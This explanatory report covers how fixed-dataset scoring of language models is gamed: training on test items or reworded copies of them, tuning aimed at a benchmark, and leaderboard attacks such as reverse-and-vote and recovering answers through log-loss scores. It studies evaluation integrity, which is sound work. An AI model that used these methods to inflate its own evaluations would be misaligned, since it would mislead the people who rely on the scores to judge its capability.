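# How fixed-dataset scoring of fine-tuned language models is gamed, and why it marks down better answers

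## What is fixed-dataset scoring, and when is a setting adversarial?

Fixed-dataset scoring grades a language model by comparing its outputs with stored answers. The dataset pairs each prompt with an answer written by a person or another model (the reference response), and it stays the same between gradings. Every model receives the same prompts and scores higher the closer its outputs are to the references. This scoring is cheap and repeatable because no human has to read the outputs. Researchers call a shared dataset with its scoring rule a benchmark, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as the dominant way of evaluating machine learning models, with a new technique counting as an advance largely if it beats the previous best score.

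Fixed-dataset scoring fails in two ways when a high score is worth more to someone than a good model. A model can climb the ranking without getting better at the task, and a model whose answers are better than the stored ones can lose points for differing from them.

Suppose an online shop wants a model to answer its customers' emails. It picks 1,000 past customer questions and stores the one reply that a staff member sent to each. Several vendors offer a model, and the shop will give the contract to the vendor whose model scores highest. One question asks whether a customer can return a kettle, and the stored reply is "Yes, within 30 days."

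### Fine-tuning and held-out data

Each vendor starts with a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. The vendor then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves on some task. Here the examples might be several thousand other emails from the shop's archive, each paired with the staff's reply. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make those replies more probable. *The Craft of Post-Training* (No Starch Press, 2026) calls this supervised form of fine-tuning the most widely used technique for adapting a pretrained model.

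A large model can memorize its training examples, so good results on them prove little. Developers usually deal with this by splitting the data. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes three parts: a training set for fitting the model, a development set for comparing versions along the way, and a test set that developers run once, or very few times, at the end. The test set is held-out data, meaning that it played no part in building the model. It also has to resemble the questions the model will get in use. If all 1,000 of the shop's questions came from the week before Christmas, the score would mostly measure how well the model answers questions about gift deliveries.

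If a vendor settles on its model without using the 1,000 held-out questions in any way, then for that model they are a random sample of what customers ask, and the share it gets right estimates the share it would get right in future. If it gets 620 right, the estimate is 62%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way at 95% confidence.

The three-point margin applies only if the model was built without using the held-out questions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, state this condition as independence between the model and the held-out data, and they point out that in practice developers rarely use a held-out set only once. The margin accounts for luck in which questions the shop drew, but not for a vendor that trained on those questions, or one that tried fifty models and submitted whichever did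 best on them. Nor does it account for a team that revises its model after seeing a held-out score, as Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout*. All of these can produce overfitting, which is a gain on the scored dataset that does not carry over to new examples of the same task.

### Three ways to measure a match

Exact-match accuracy is the percentage of outputs identical to a reference, usually after the scorer strips out punctuation and articles. For the kettle question, "Yes, within 30 days" earns the point but "Yes, you have 30 days to return it" does not. This works well where the answer is a single letter, as in MMLU, a widely quoted test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, but longer answers can be marked wrong even when they are correct. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test whose answers are short passages from Wikipedia articles, measured human performance by scoring one person's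 answer to each question against other people's answers. Humans scored 77.0%, and most of the misses came from harmless extra words, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" where someone else had put "monsoon trough".

Word overlap gives partial credit. Its simplest version, unigram F1, treats the output and the reference as bags of single words. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the output. "Yes, you have 30 days to return it" has eight words, three of which ("yes", "30", "days") are among the four in the stored reply, so precision is 3/8, recall is 3/4, and F1 is 0.5. The human score in *SQuAD* rose to 86.8% on this measure, helped by a rule that compares each answer with several references and keeps the best match. The shop has only one reply per question,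 so its vendors don't benefit from such a rule.

The two best-known overlap scores also count runs of consecutive words (n-grams). BLEU, designed for machine translation, emphasizes precision, and ROUGE, designed for summaries, emphasizes recall. Longer runs make the comparison stricter. The shop's stored reply has three two-word runs, and the longer answer contains only one of them, "30 days". Newer scores compare numerical representations of the text instead of the words themselves. They are still reference-based, and *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) says the same of almost all commonly used measures of generated text.

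Cross-entropy loss works differently, because the model doesn't write anything. The scorer feeds it the question and then the stored reply, one word at a time, and records the probability that the model gave to each word before seeing it. (Real systems work with tokens, which are often pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.) For a reply of N words the loss is

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(word 1) + ln p(word 2) + … + ln p(word N)]

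where each probability takes the question and the preceding words of the reply as given. Suppose a model assigns 0.5 to "Yes", 0.1 to "within", 0.5 to "30" and 0.8 to "days". The four negative logarithms are 0.69, 2.30, 0.69 and 0.22, and their average is 0.98. More than half of the total comes from "within", a word that has little to do with whether the answer is right. The model may simply have given more weight to "you have".

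Papers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss (2.66 in this case). Jurafsky and Martin give figures for three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. A model that ignores context has a perplexity of 962, one that uses the previous word has 170, and one that uses the previous two has 109. The loss falls from 6.87 for the first model to 4.69 for the third. Such comparisons are valid only between models with the same vocabulary.

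Cross-entropy is also what fine-tuning reduces on the training examples, so a vendor that got hold of the 1,000 stored replies could improve this score simply by fine-tuning on them.

### What the contestant may know

In this report, the contestant submits a model and the scorer computes its score. A setting is adversarial when the contestant gains from a high score, chooses which model to submit, and may know something about how the test works or what is in it. The shop's tender meets these conditions, as does a research group that needs a record score to get a paper accepted. An automated search that runs hundreds of training jobs and keeps the highest-scoring model applies the same pressure, so a setting can be adversarial without bad faith or even a human contestant.

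What a contestant can do depends on what it knows, and four kinds of knowledge matter:

- The items. A vendor that has seen the 1,000 questions, but not the replies, can write good answers to exactly those questions and fine-tune on them. The model's handling of every other question may stay as it was.
- The answers. With the stored replies as well, the vendor can fine-tune until the model recites them.
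- The scoring rule. If the vendor learns that the shop uses unigram F1, it can train for short replies in the staff's usual phrasing, which raise the overlap whether or not they help the customer.
- Past scores. A vendor that may submit repeatedly can keep each change that raised its score and discard the rest, and so fit its model to replies it has never seen.

Contestants often have several of these at once. Moritz Hardt writes in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that, according to statistical theory, test sets should be locked in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet for anyone to download. Language models also train on huge crawls of the web, and the scorer can't tell what was in them. A model may therefore have absorbed the questions and answers of a public test without its developer intending it.

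A score can mislead even when there are no rival vendors. A company that builds its own model and wants an accurate measure of it can still fool itself by testing on the same 1,000 questions every week and keeping whatever changes seem to help. But it has less reason than a competing vendor to ignore the problem, and nothing to gain by hiding it.

### Goodhart's law and its limits

The standard explanation for this is Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits in British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces Strathern's wording back to Goodhart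 through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin, and notes that attempts to formalize the law mathematically are recent.

The law is a fine warning but a thin explanation, because several different processes can produce the outcome it describes. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four, and the shop could run into any of them. In the regressional kind, a score is part ability and part luck, so the top scorer in a large field was probably lucky as well as good. This affects every imperfect measure. In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds among ordinary models breaks down at extreme scores. Closer agreement with the staff may well go with better service up to a point, but a near-perfect match on free text suggests copying. In the causal kind, the scorer's own intervention breaks the link between score and quality, as when the shop rewrites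 its stored replies to a rigid template and every vendor's score goes up while the customers notice no difference. The adversarial kind requires another party with its own goals, who acts knowing what the scorer will measure. The paper's example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

Nor does the law always bite. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the gap between the two, and ask what happens to G among the candidates with the highest M. It depends on how often the gap takes extreme values:

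- If G and ξ both follow normal distributions, harder selection on M does weaken the correlation between M and G, but extremely slowly.
- If G is bounded and ξ follows an exponential distribution, G climbs to a plateau, after which a higher M is useless but harmless.
- If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of G, the correlation turns negative, and among the top candidates a higher score goes with a worse result.

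El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when the gap between M and G is thick-tailed, selecting more narrowly than about the top 49% can be counterproductive, even if M and G have an overall correlation of 0.9.

Most of these results assume that ξ is independent of G, which means roughly that errors in the score are unrelated to how good the model is. This is reasonable when the errors come from chance, but not when a vendor has the stored replies, because the vendor can raise ξ at will and has the most to gain from doing so when its model is weak. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop the assumption in one worst-case construction, and show that selecting on M can then make the expected value of G arbitrarily low.

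### Two separate questions

Strathern's wording also implies that the measure was good before anyone aimed at it. That is very doubtful for matching scores, because agreement with the reference may not be the right aim at all. This problem is separate from gaming, which raises the question of whether the score reflects ability on new items.

Three vendors show how these can differ. The first has fine-tuned on the 1,000 stored replies, so it gets a perfect score, but its model is no better than before on new emails. The second has done everything honestly, and its model imitates the shop's staff as well on new questions as on the old ones. Its score accurately predicts how well the model will imitate the staff, but the model will also be curt or mistaken where they were. The third vendor's model writes fuller and more helpful replies than the staff did, and scores lower as a result. "Yes,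 you have 30 days to return it" got an F1 of 0.5, while the wrong answer "Yes, within 90 days" would get 0.75.

*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) calls similarity to a reference a proxy for quality, and notes that people can often express the same information in many ways, none of them necessarily better than the others. To know how good the proxy is, we have to check it against something outside the dataset. Jurafsky and Martin make the same point about perplexity: the only way to know whether an improvement helps is to put the model to work and measure the result. For the shop, that would mean counting how many customers got their problem solved. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Belz and Gatt of systems that describe objects so that people can pick them out. It found that producing human-like text may have no relation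 to how well people then perform the task.

The shop could write 1,000 new questions, have the same staff answer them, and score every vendor again. That would expose the first vendor, but the third would still lose to the second.

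## How does training on the test data raise a score?

Fine-tuning on a stored reply teaches a model to reproduce it. In the kettle example, a vendor's model gave the four words of "Yes, within 30 days" probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. If the model picks each word at random according to these probabilities, the chance that it writes exactly this reply is their product, 2%. When the vendor fine-tunes on the stored reply, training raises all four probabilities and pushes hardest on "within", the least probable word. After a few passes the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, which lowers the loss from 0.98 to 0.07 and raises the chance of the exact reply to 76%. If the scorer has the model always write its most probable word, which is common, the model gives the stored reply every time.

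The model never had to work out the shop's returns policy. The same steps would have taught it "Yes, within 90 days" if that had been the stored reply. The vendor's training charts don't show anything wrong. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the loss falls, benchmark accuracy rises and the gradients look normal, just as they would if the model had really improved.

### What memorized items add to a score

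Suppose a model answers 55% of new questions correctly, and its vendor has made it memorize half of the test. It gets the whole memorized half right, plus 55% of the other half:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.775

A model with a true accuracy of 55% that has memorized half the test scores 77.5%, but it still gets 55% on new questions. In general, if a is the true accuracy and m is the memorized share of the test, the score is m + (1 − m)a, so memorizing adds m(1 − a). Weak models gain the most. Memorizing half the test adds 22.5 points to the score of a model with a true accuracy of 55%, but only 5 points for one with a true accuracy of 90%. The memorizing vendor would win the shop's contract over an honest rival with a true accuracy of 75%, and memorizing about 44% of the items would have been enough to tie.

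The formula assumes that recall is perfect, that the memorized items are no easier or harder than the rest, and that training on them leaves the other answers alone. One real case comes fairly close. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, took Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters and public training data, and fine-tuned it on exact copies of half the problems in MBPP, a test of short Python programs. Accuracy on the copied half went from 46.4% to 63.0%. On the other half it reached 48.8%, a change well within the margin of error. Running the formula backwards, the model behaved as if it had memorized about 31% of the copied problems. (The starting point wasn't clean, because Olmo 3's original training data already contained close equivalents of every MBPP problem.)

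### Repetition and forgetting

*Data Contamination* (2022), by Inbal Magar and Roy Schwartz, was an early controlled study of how often a model must see an item before it can recall it. Magar and Schwartz mixed copies of a sentiment-classification test into the Wikipedia text on which they trained BERT, a small early language model. The more copies they added, the more BERT memorized the test items and the more this raised its test score. Memorization also grew when they added Wikipedia text in proportion to the copies, so the number of exposures matters, not just their share of the training data.

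Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, did this on a larger scale. They trained models from scratch and scattered questions from seven multiple-choice and yes/no benchmarks through the training text, after filtering out near-duplicates that would have spoiled the comparison. Some questions appeared 4 times, some 12, 32 or 144 times, and 10,000 never appeared. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the amount recommended by a well-known rule of thumb called the Chinchilla scaling law. The table gives the accuracy (in percent) on each group of questions.

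| Parameters | Never seen | 4 times | 12 times | 32 times | 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Larger models need fewer repetitions to memorize the test questions. By the formula above, four exposures raised the smallest model's score as much as memorizing about 10% of the questions would, and the largest model's as much as memorizing about 32%. At 144 exposures, the scores no longer reflect differences in real ability, and the smallest model has the highest score in the column.

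The advantage from contamination can also fade with further training. Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on test questions early on, then continued with new text. After a further five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, even the questions it had seen 144 times gave it no advantage. Some of the advantage remained when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead. They also inserted four copies of each question from four benchmarks partway through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training.

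This is reassuring about a test that leaked into a web crawl by accident, since many recent models train on far more than the Chinchilla amount of text. Deliberate cheating remains much more of a concern because fine-tuning comes at the end, and a vendor that has just trained its model on the shop's 1,000 replies has no reason to then train it on billions of words of other text.

### Training on rephrased items

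By 2023, training on the test data was familiar enough to parody. Rylan Schaeffer's spoof paper *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need* presented a tiny model that scored very high on benchmarks after training on them.

The same year, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that training on reworded test questions also raises a score. They had a strong language model such as GPT-4 rewrite each test question, checked the rewrite for runs of words in common with the original, and asked for another version if the check flagged it. "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", with every number in the problem unchanged. Then they fine-tuned small models on the rewritten questions and tested them on the originals.

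Fine-tuning on reworded test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test. CodeLlama, a related model of the same size built for programming, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on the coding test HumanEval, where GPT-4, then among the strongest models in the world, scored 67.0%. Training on the original test questions gave 100% on all three benchmarks, so rewording made the cheating only somewhat less effective. Training on translated questions also raised scores. Llama 2 scored 80.9% on the English MMLU after fine-tuning on a Chinese version, although CodeLlama reached only 48.2% on HumanEval after fine-tuning on a version in the programming language C.

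A model can link an answer to both a question's exact wording and what it is about. This makes training on the test data harder to detect and define. Yang and colleagues found two GSM8K problems, one in the training set and one in the test set, with the same question about the ages of three relatives or friends but different names and numbers. They leave open whether that counts as contamination.

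### Gains that spread to other items in the test

Spiesberger and colleagues extended this work to semantic duplicates, problems that look different from a test item but need the same solution. Their results on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories, don't fit the memorization formula. After fine-tuning on exact copies of half the puzzles, Olmo 3 rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the half it had never seen. Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates raised scores just as much. The training examples included worked reasoning by a much stronger model, which probably helped, since reasoning from better models led to bigger gains.

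Such a model does improve on new MuSR puzzles, but its accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed flat at about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization. The evidence that it is shallow is weak, because Olmo 3 started barely above random guessing on the detective puzzles and might not have improved there anyway. Results on the other benchmarks are mixed. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, a set of logic grids, and one type of duplicate made the model worse. Training on MBPP duplicates raised the score on unseen MBPP problems by 7 points and the score on HumanEval, a different coding test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like learning to program.

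Contamination in these experiments was high, since the model trained on little besides contaminated data. In a further run, Spiesberger and colleagues used a level they had estimated from real training data. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and fine-tuned a second version of each with 500 of those examples replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR items, four for each of 125 puzzles. The second versions scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 puzzles. For one of the three models, part of the gap came from the clean version getting worse during training.

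A scorer might hold back half of the test to catch cheating. On MBPP, this would have exposed the model that trained on exact copies, but on MuSR it would have made the gain look real.

### When the model has to write out a long answer

Most of the experiments so far used questions where the model picks an option or gives a short answer. Reciting a full solution is harder, because one wrong word can lead the model away from the memorized text. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied this with MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size (34 to 344 million parameters) and number of copies of the test in the training text (0 to 3,162).

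Models this small can't do competition math, and without contamination they solved almost none of the problems. Adding up to about 10 copies of the test problems to the training data hardly changed their scores, but around 100 copies raised them sharply. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The gains came entirely from recall, since the contaminated models solved at most 0.04% of the problems when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded them or changed only the numbers.

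This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, whose models performed very well despite a change of wording. The most likely explanation is model size. A model with 13 billion parameters and ordinary pretraining can already match different wordings of the same question, so it can apply an answer learned for one wording to another. A model with 344 million parameters may be matching little more than the string of words. The answers also differ, since picking an option requires much less exact recall than writing out a proof.

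Cross-entropy loss responds to much lower levels of contamination than accuracy does. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve of the form L = E + C₀ × C^(−α), where L is the loss on the test solutions, C is the computing power spent on training, and C₀ and α are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, which they estimated at 3.59 without contamination. Adding a single copy of the test to the training data brought almost every model's loss below 3.59, which by this estimate no amount of uncontaminated training could do. The estimate relies on extrapolating from small models, but even if it is wrong, ranking models by their loss on the reference solutions rewards contamination too slight to produce a single extra correct solution.

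The length of an answer matters because the model has to reproduce every word. With an average loss of 0.07 per word, as in the kettle example, a model that samples its words at random reproduces a four-word reply 76% of the time and a 100-word reply about 0.1% of the time. In practice, memorized text gets easier to continue the further the model is into it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss on the t-th token as roughly E + A × t^(−α), with new values for the constants. If E is clearly above zero, the chance of reciting the whole answer shrinks exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the chance shrinks more slowly but still approaches zero. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the losses fall so quickly that their total stays finite, and the chance stays above a fixed level however long the answer is.

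Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word, affects how well it can recite memorized answers. At temperature zero the model always writes its most probable word, which makes recitation easier. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of lightly contaminated models roughly in half, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. The drop was largest on long solutions. With 316 copies of the test data in its training text, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and practically all of it at 400 tokens.

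Further training on fresh text diluted the contamination, as Bordt and colleagues would predict. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test, but raised it for those that had seen more. In 14 of 17 conditions, it also lowered the loss on altered problems that the models had never seen. The more heavily contaminated models were learning some math while forgetting the test, and the forgetting had the larger effect on their scores. A company that looked only at those scores would have concluded that the fine-tuning was a mistake.

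### Tuning for a benchmark without using its items

A contestant can also raise its score without touching a test item. Benchmark-targeted tuning means training towards a test's style, format or topics. One of the shop's vendors might know that staff replies are short and mostly about returns and deliveries. It could generate 5,000 made-up emails on those subjects, write a curt answer to each, and fine-tune on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and lists some common forms of it, such as generating examples similar to the test's, tuning to its answer format and guessing what the grader rewards. (It also reports actual test items surfacing in released models, which is a separate matter.)

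The paper tested two recent models on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of them, with changed requirements or starting code. On the altered versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Tuning aimed at the benchmark could explain these drops, but so could leaked tasks or alterations that happened to make the tasks harder.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt have better evidence, because they changed how much the models trained for the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025) covers 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. It models accuracy as

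A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computing power used for pretraining, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, r is the accuracy of a random guess, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. That leaves θ as the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same computing power. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

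Then they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K, none of it taken from the tests. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both. They also recreated the lead by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models, which then scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 higher on GSM8K than the same models without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning both groups made the difference vanish again.

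Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the newer models had become better at multiple choice and didn't necessarily know more. MMLU normally lists four options and asks for a letter. The scorer can instead leave out the list, attach each option to the question in turn, and take the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead on MMLU. ARC and HellaSwag normally use this second method, and newer models had no significant lead on them either until the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options, which produced a lead of 11 or 12 points. Memorized test items can't easily explain a lead that depends on the question format.

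### Is it fair preparation?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard any of this as cheating. Predicting the next word is very different from answering exam questions, so developers have good reason to train models for the exam task. The researchers compare this to training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 meters above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and it became a normal part of the sport. The researchers also think a ban wouldn't work for language models, because nobody can reliably establish what a model has trained on.

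Spiesberger and colleagues, who are more worried about contamination, acknowledge a broader version of this defense, which is that perhaps developers should train models on every common task. A customer who wants a common task done doesn't care whether the model could handle an uncommon one. They reply that developers should then say openly that their tests no longer measure performance on unfamiliar problems, and that even very thorough practice may not be equivalent to the ability to solve such problems.

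The objection to benchmark-targeted tuning is that it ruins comparisons between models. Before the extra fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2 and the older Pythia models, which did no better than chance on either benchmark. Afterwards, the three families performed about equally for the computing power they had used. The progress since November 2023, measured by the best accuracy at each level of computing power, shrank to about a sixth of its earlier size.

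How much this matters depends on what the test is for. Getting better at choosing between the letters A and D raises an MMLU score but is of very little use outside the test. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 math problems may well make a model better at math, and a newer model that leads by 19 points may be the better one to use without further training. The equal scores after fine-tuning show that the older models could catch up with the same training. That's important to a company choosing a model to adapt, and less important to one that will use the model as is. In the shop's case, a vendor that trains its model on made-up customer emails is training it for the actual job. The curt replies are the only problem, if customers would have preferred fuller ones.

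Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose routinely giving every model the same fine-tuning on relevant material before testing it, as they did in their experiment. Choosing this material is difficult. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that on reasoning tasks, fine-tuning the same model on different datasets can give substantially different scores, so the choice of dataset can affect the ranking. The usual training set for MMLU mostly exercises reading comprehension, while the test is about general knowledge. In fields such as medicine, creating a suitable set would require expensive work by experts. The paper proposes a form of reinforcement learning at test time that doesn't require a training set.

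To apply the correction in its tender, the shop would fine-tune every vendor's model on the same archive of emails before scoring it. The shop would need enough access to each model to train it, which a vendor may refuse. The correction would also do little about the vendor whose model had memorized the 1,000 replies, because the extra training wouldn't remove the memorized replies.

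## Can a contestant overfit to answers it never sees?

A scorer can keep its stored answers secret and publish only the scores. Contestants then can't train on the answers, but each score still reveals something about them. A contestant that submits many times can combine the information from earlier scores to overfit to the hidden answers, which is called adaptive overfitting.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the shop replaces its test with 1,000 yes/no questions, such as whether a particular customer can still return a kettle. The right answer is "yes" about half the time, so a model that guesses scores about 50%.

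### Choosing the luckiest model

The simplest approach is to submit many models and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a vendor submits 50 models that guess independently, each with a 50% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions. Their scores will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The highest of 50 such scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 53.6%, but the model that got it would still average 50% on new questions.

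This gain of 3.6 points grows very slowly with the number of models. The best of 1,000 guessing models would score about 55%, and the best of a million less than 58%. If contestants could only choose their luckiest model, a scorer could allow many submissions without inflating the top score much.

### Combining many scores

A vendor that keeps only its best model ignores what the other 49 scores revealed. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that uses them. It works as follows, in a slightly modified version from Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*:

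1. Submit many lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Reverse every list that scored below 50%, turning each "yes" into "no" and each "no" into "yes". A list that scored 48.7% would now score 51.3%.
3. Answer each question the way most of the lists now answer it, and submit the result.

(Blum and Hardt's original version drops the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them.)

With 1,000 questions, a random list misses 50% by an average of 1.26 points in one direction or the other. After the reversals, the average list is therefore right on 51.26% of the questions. With 100 lists, each question gets an average of 51.26 correct votes, with a standard deviation of 5. The correct answer is ahead by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is enough for it to win the vote on 60% of the questions. In general, with n questions and k random lists, the expected score is about

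Φ(√(2k / (πn)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula gives 79% for 1,000 lists, and in Zheng's simulation the attacker's score rose from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions.

A cruder attack is to change one answer at a time and check whether the score goes up or down, which reveals one answer per submission. The table compares the expected scores (in percent) of the three approaches.

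| Approach | 100 submissions, 1,000 questions | 1,000 submissions, 1,000 questions | 1,000 submissions, 50,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best random list | 54.0 | 55.1 | 50.7 |
| Change one answer at a time | 55.0 | 100 | 51.0 |
| Reverse and vote | 60.0 | 78.8 | 54.5 |

Voting works best when there are far fewer submissions than questions. Blum and Hardt prove that it still works if rounding leaves the scores accurate only to within 1/√n, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 questions. Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, was giving scores to five decimal places.

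The attacker learns nothing about the task. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 hidden answers and computed the published score from 4,000 of them. The attack inflated that score, but the attacker's final list of answers was right on only about half of the other 8,000.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) points out that attacks of this kind treat each question separately. A vendor that must submit a model instead of a list of answers can therefore carry out the same attack without seeing the questions. Each submitted model could answer "yes" or "no" by applying its own arbitrary rule to the question's text, and the final model could take a vote among the rules. The vote would be no better than a coin toss on a new customer's question.

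### How fast the error can grow

If a vendor fixes all k of its models before seeing any scores, the largest gap between a model's score and its true accuracy is of order √(log k / n). If later models can depend on earlier scores, the gap can reach order √(k / n).

The difference grows with k. On a 1,000-question test, if the models are fixed in advance, the standard bound guarantees with 95% confidence that no score is off by more than 6.4 points for 100 models, or 8.0 points for 10,000. The voting attack gains 10 points with 100 submissions and more than 49 points with 10,000. If the scorer returns every score, the test must grow in proportion to the number of submissions to keep the possible error constant.

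The attack needs very little feedback. A vendor can prepare all its random lists in advance, and only the last submission depends on the scores. Banning contestants from changing their models between submissions would therefore not stop the attack if they could still use the scores to choose a final submission.

### Tests with more than two possible answers

The attack gets harder as the number of possible answers increases. Learning that an answer is wrong settles a yes/no question but leaves 99 possibilities when there are 100 options. Random lists of answers also differ less in score. On 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of their scores is 1.6 points with two options and 0.3 points with 100.

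Feldman and colleagues proved that with m options, an attacker who starts out knowing nothing can gain at most about √(k / (mn)), ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as k is smaller than about n/m. The attacker therefore needs about m times as many submissions for the same gain. For larger k, the limit is about k/n. The practical attack that Feldman and colleagues designed fell short of the limit, and they left open whether any efficient attack could reach it. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, found an efficient attack that does.

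Acharya and Suresh's attack is to divide the questions into groups and look for an answer that is unusually common in each. For the shop's test, a vendor could first answer "no" to everything, then make 100 submissions that each answer "yes" to a different group of ten questions. From the change in the score, the vendor can work out how many of those ten answers are "yes", and then give the whole group the more common answer. If the hidden answers are in random order, this gets about 62% right.

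Real attackers usually have a decent model to start from, which helps them a lot. Feldman and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories, starting from a standard model that was 75.1% accurate. Their attack used the model's own probabilities and gained only 0.42 points in 5,200 submissions. It gained 1.44 points when they attacked only the 10,000 images on which the model was least confident. When they also restricted the choice to the model's two most likely categories for each image, effectively reducing the options from 1,000 to two, it gained 3.0 points.

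Three points is a small gain for more than 5,000 submissions, though it could still decide a close contest. MMLU, with its four options, should be easier to overfit this way than ImageNet. Free text scored by exact match should be harder, unless the contestant's model can already narrow the stored reply down to a few likely wordings.

### Scores that reveal more than accuracy

The calculations so far assume that the scorer returns the percentage of correct answers. A contestant can learn far more if it returns cross-entropy loss (usually called log loss in data-mining contests), because they can choose probabilities that give every possible combination of answers a different score.

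Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, gives an example with two questions and three options, A, B and C. The contestant gives A and B probabilities of e⁻² and e⁻¹ on the first question, and e⁻⁸ and e⁻⁴ on the second, and gives C the rest. If the right answers are A and then B, the loss is (2 + 4) / 2 = 3. The other eight combinations all give different losses, ranging from 0.36 to 5, so a contestant who gets back a loss of 3 knows both answers.

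Whitehill used this method in a 2017 Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening, which had 512 test images in three categories. Contestants could submit up to five times a day. Whitehill recovered up to six answers per submission, setting the probabilities for all the unexplored images to one third so that their contribution to the loss was known. Six images have 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations of answers, and Whitehill couldn't find probabilities that kept the losses far enough apart for seven. After 98 rounds, Whitehill knew all 512 answers. Without training a model on the images, Whitehill achieved a loss of 0.00000 and tied with several others for fourth place out of 848.

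The 512 images made up only a quarter of the set used for the final ranking, and Whitehill dropped to 225th. The $100,000 prize would have been at risk if the organizers had awarded it on the first 512 images.

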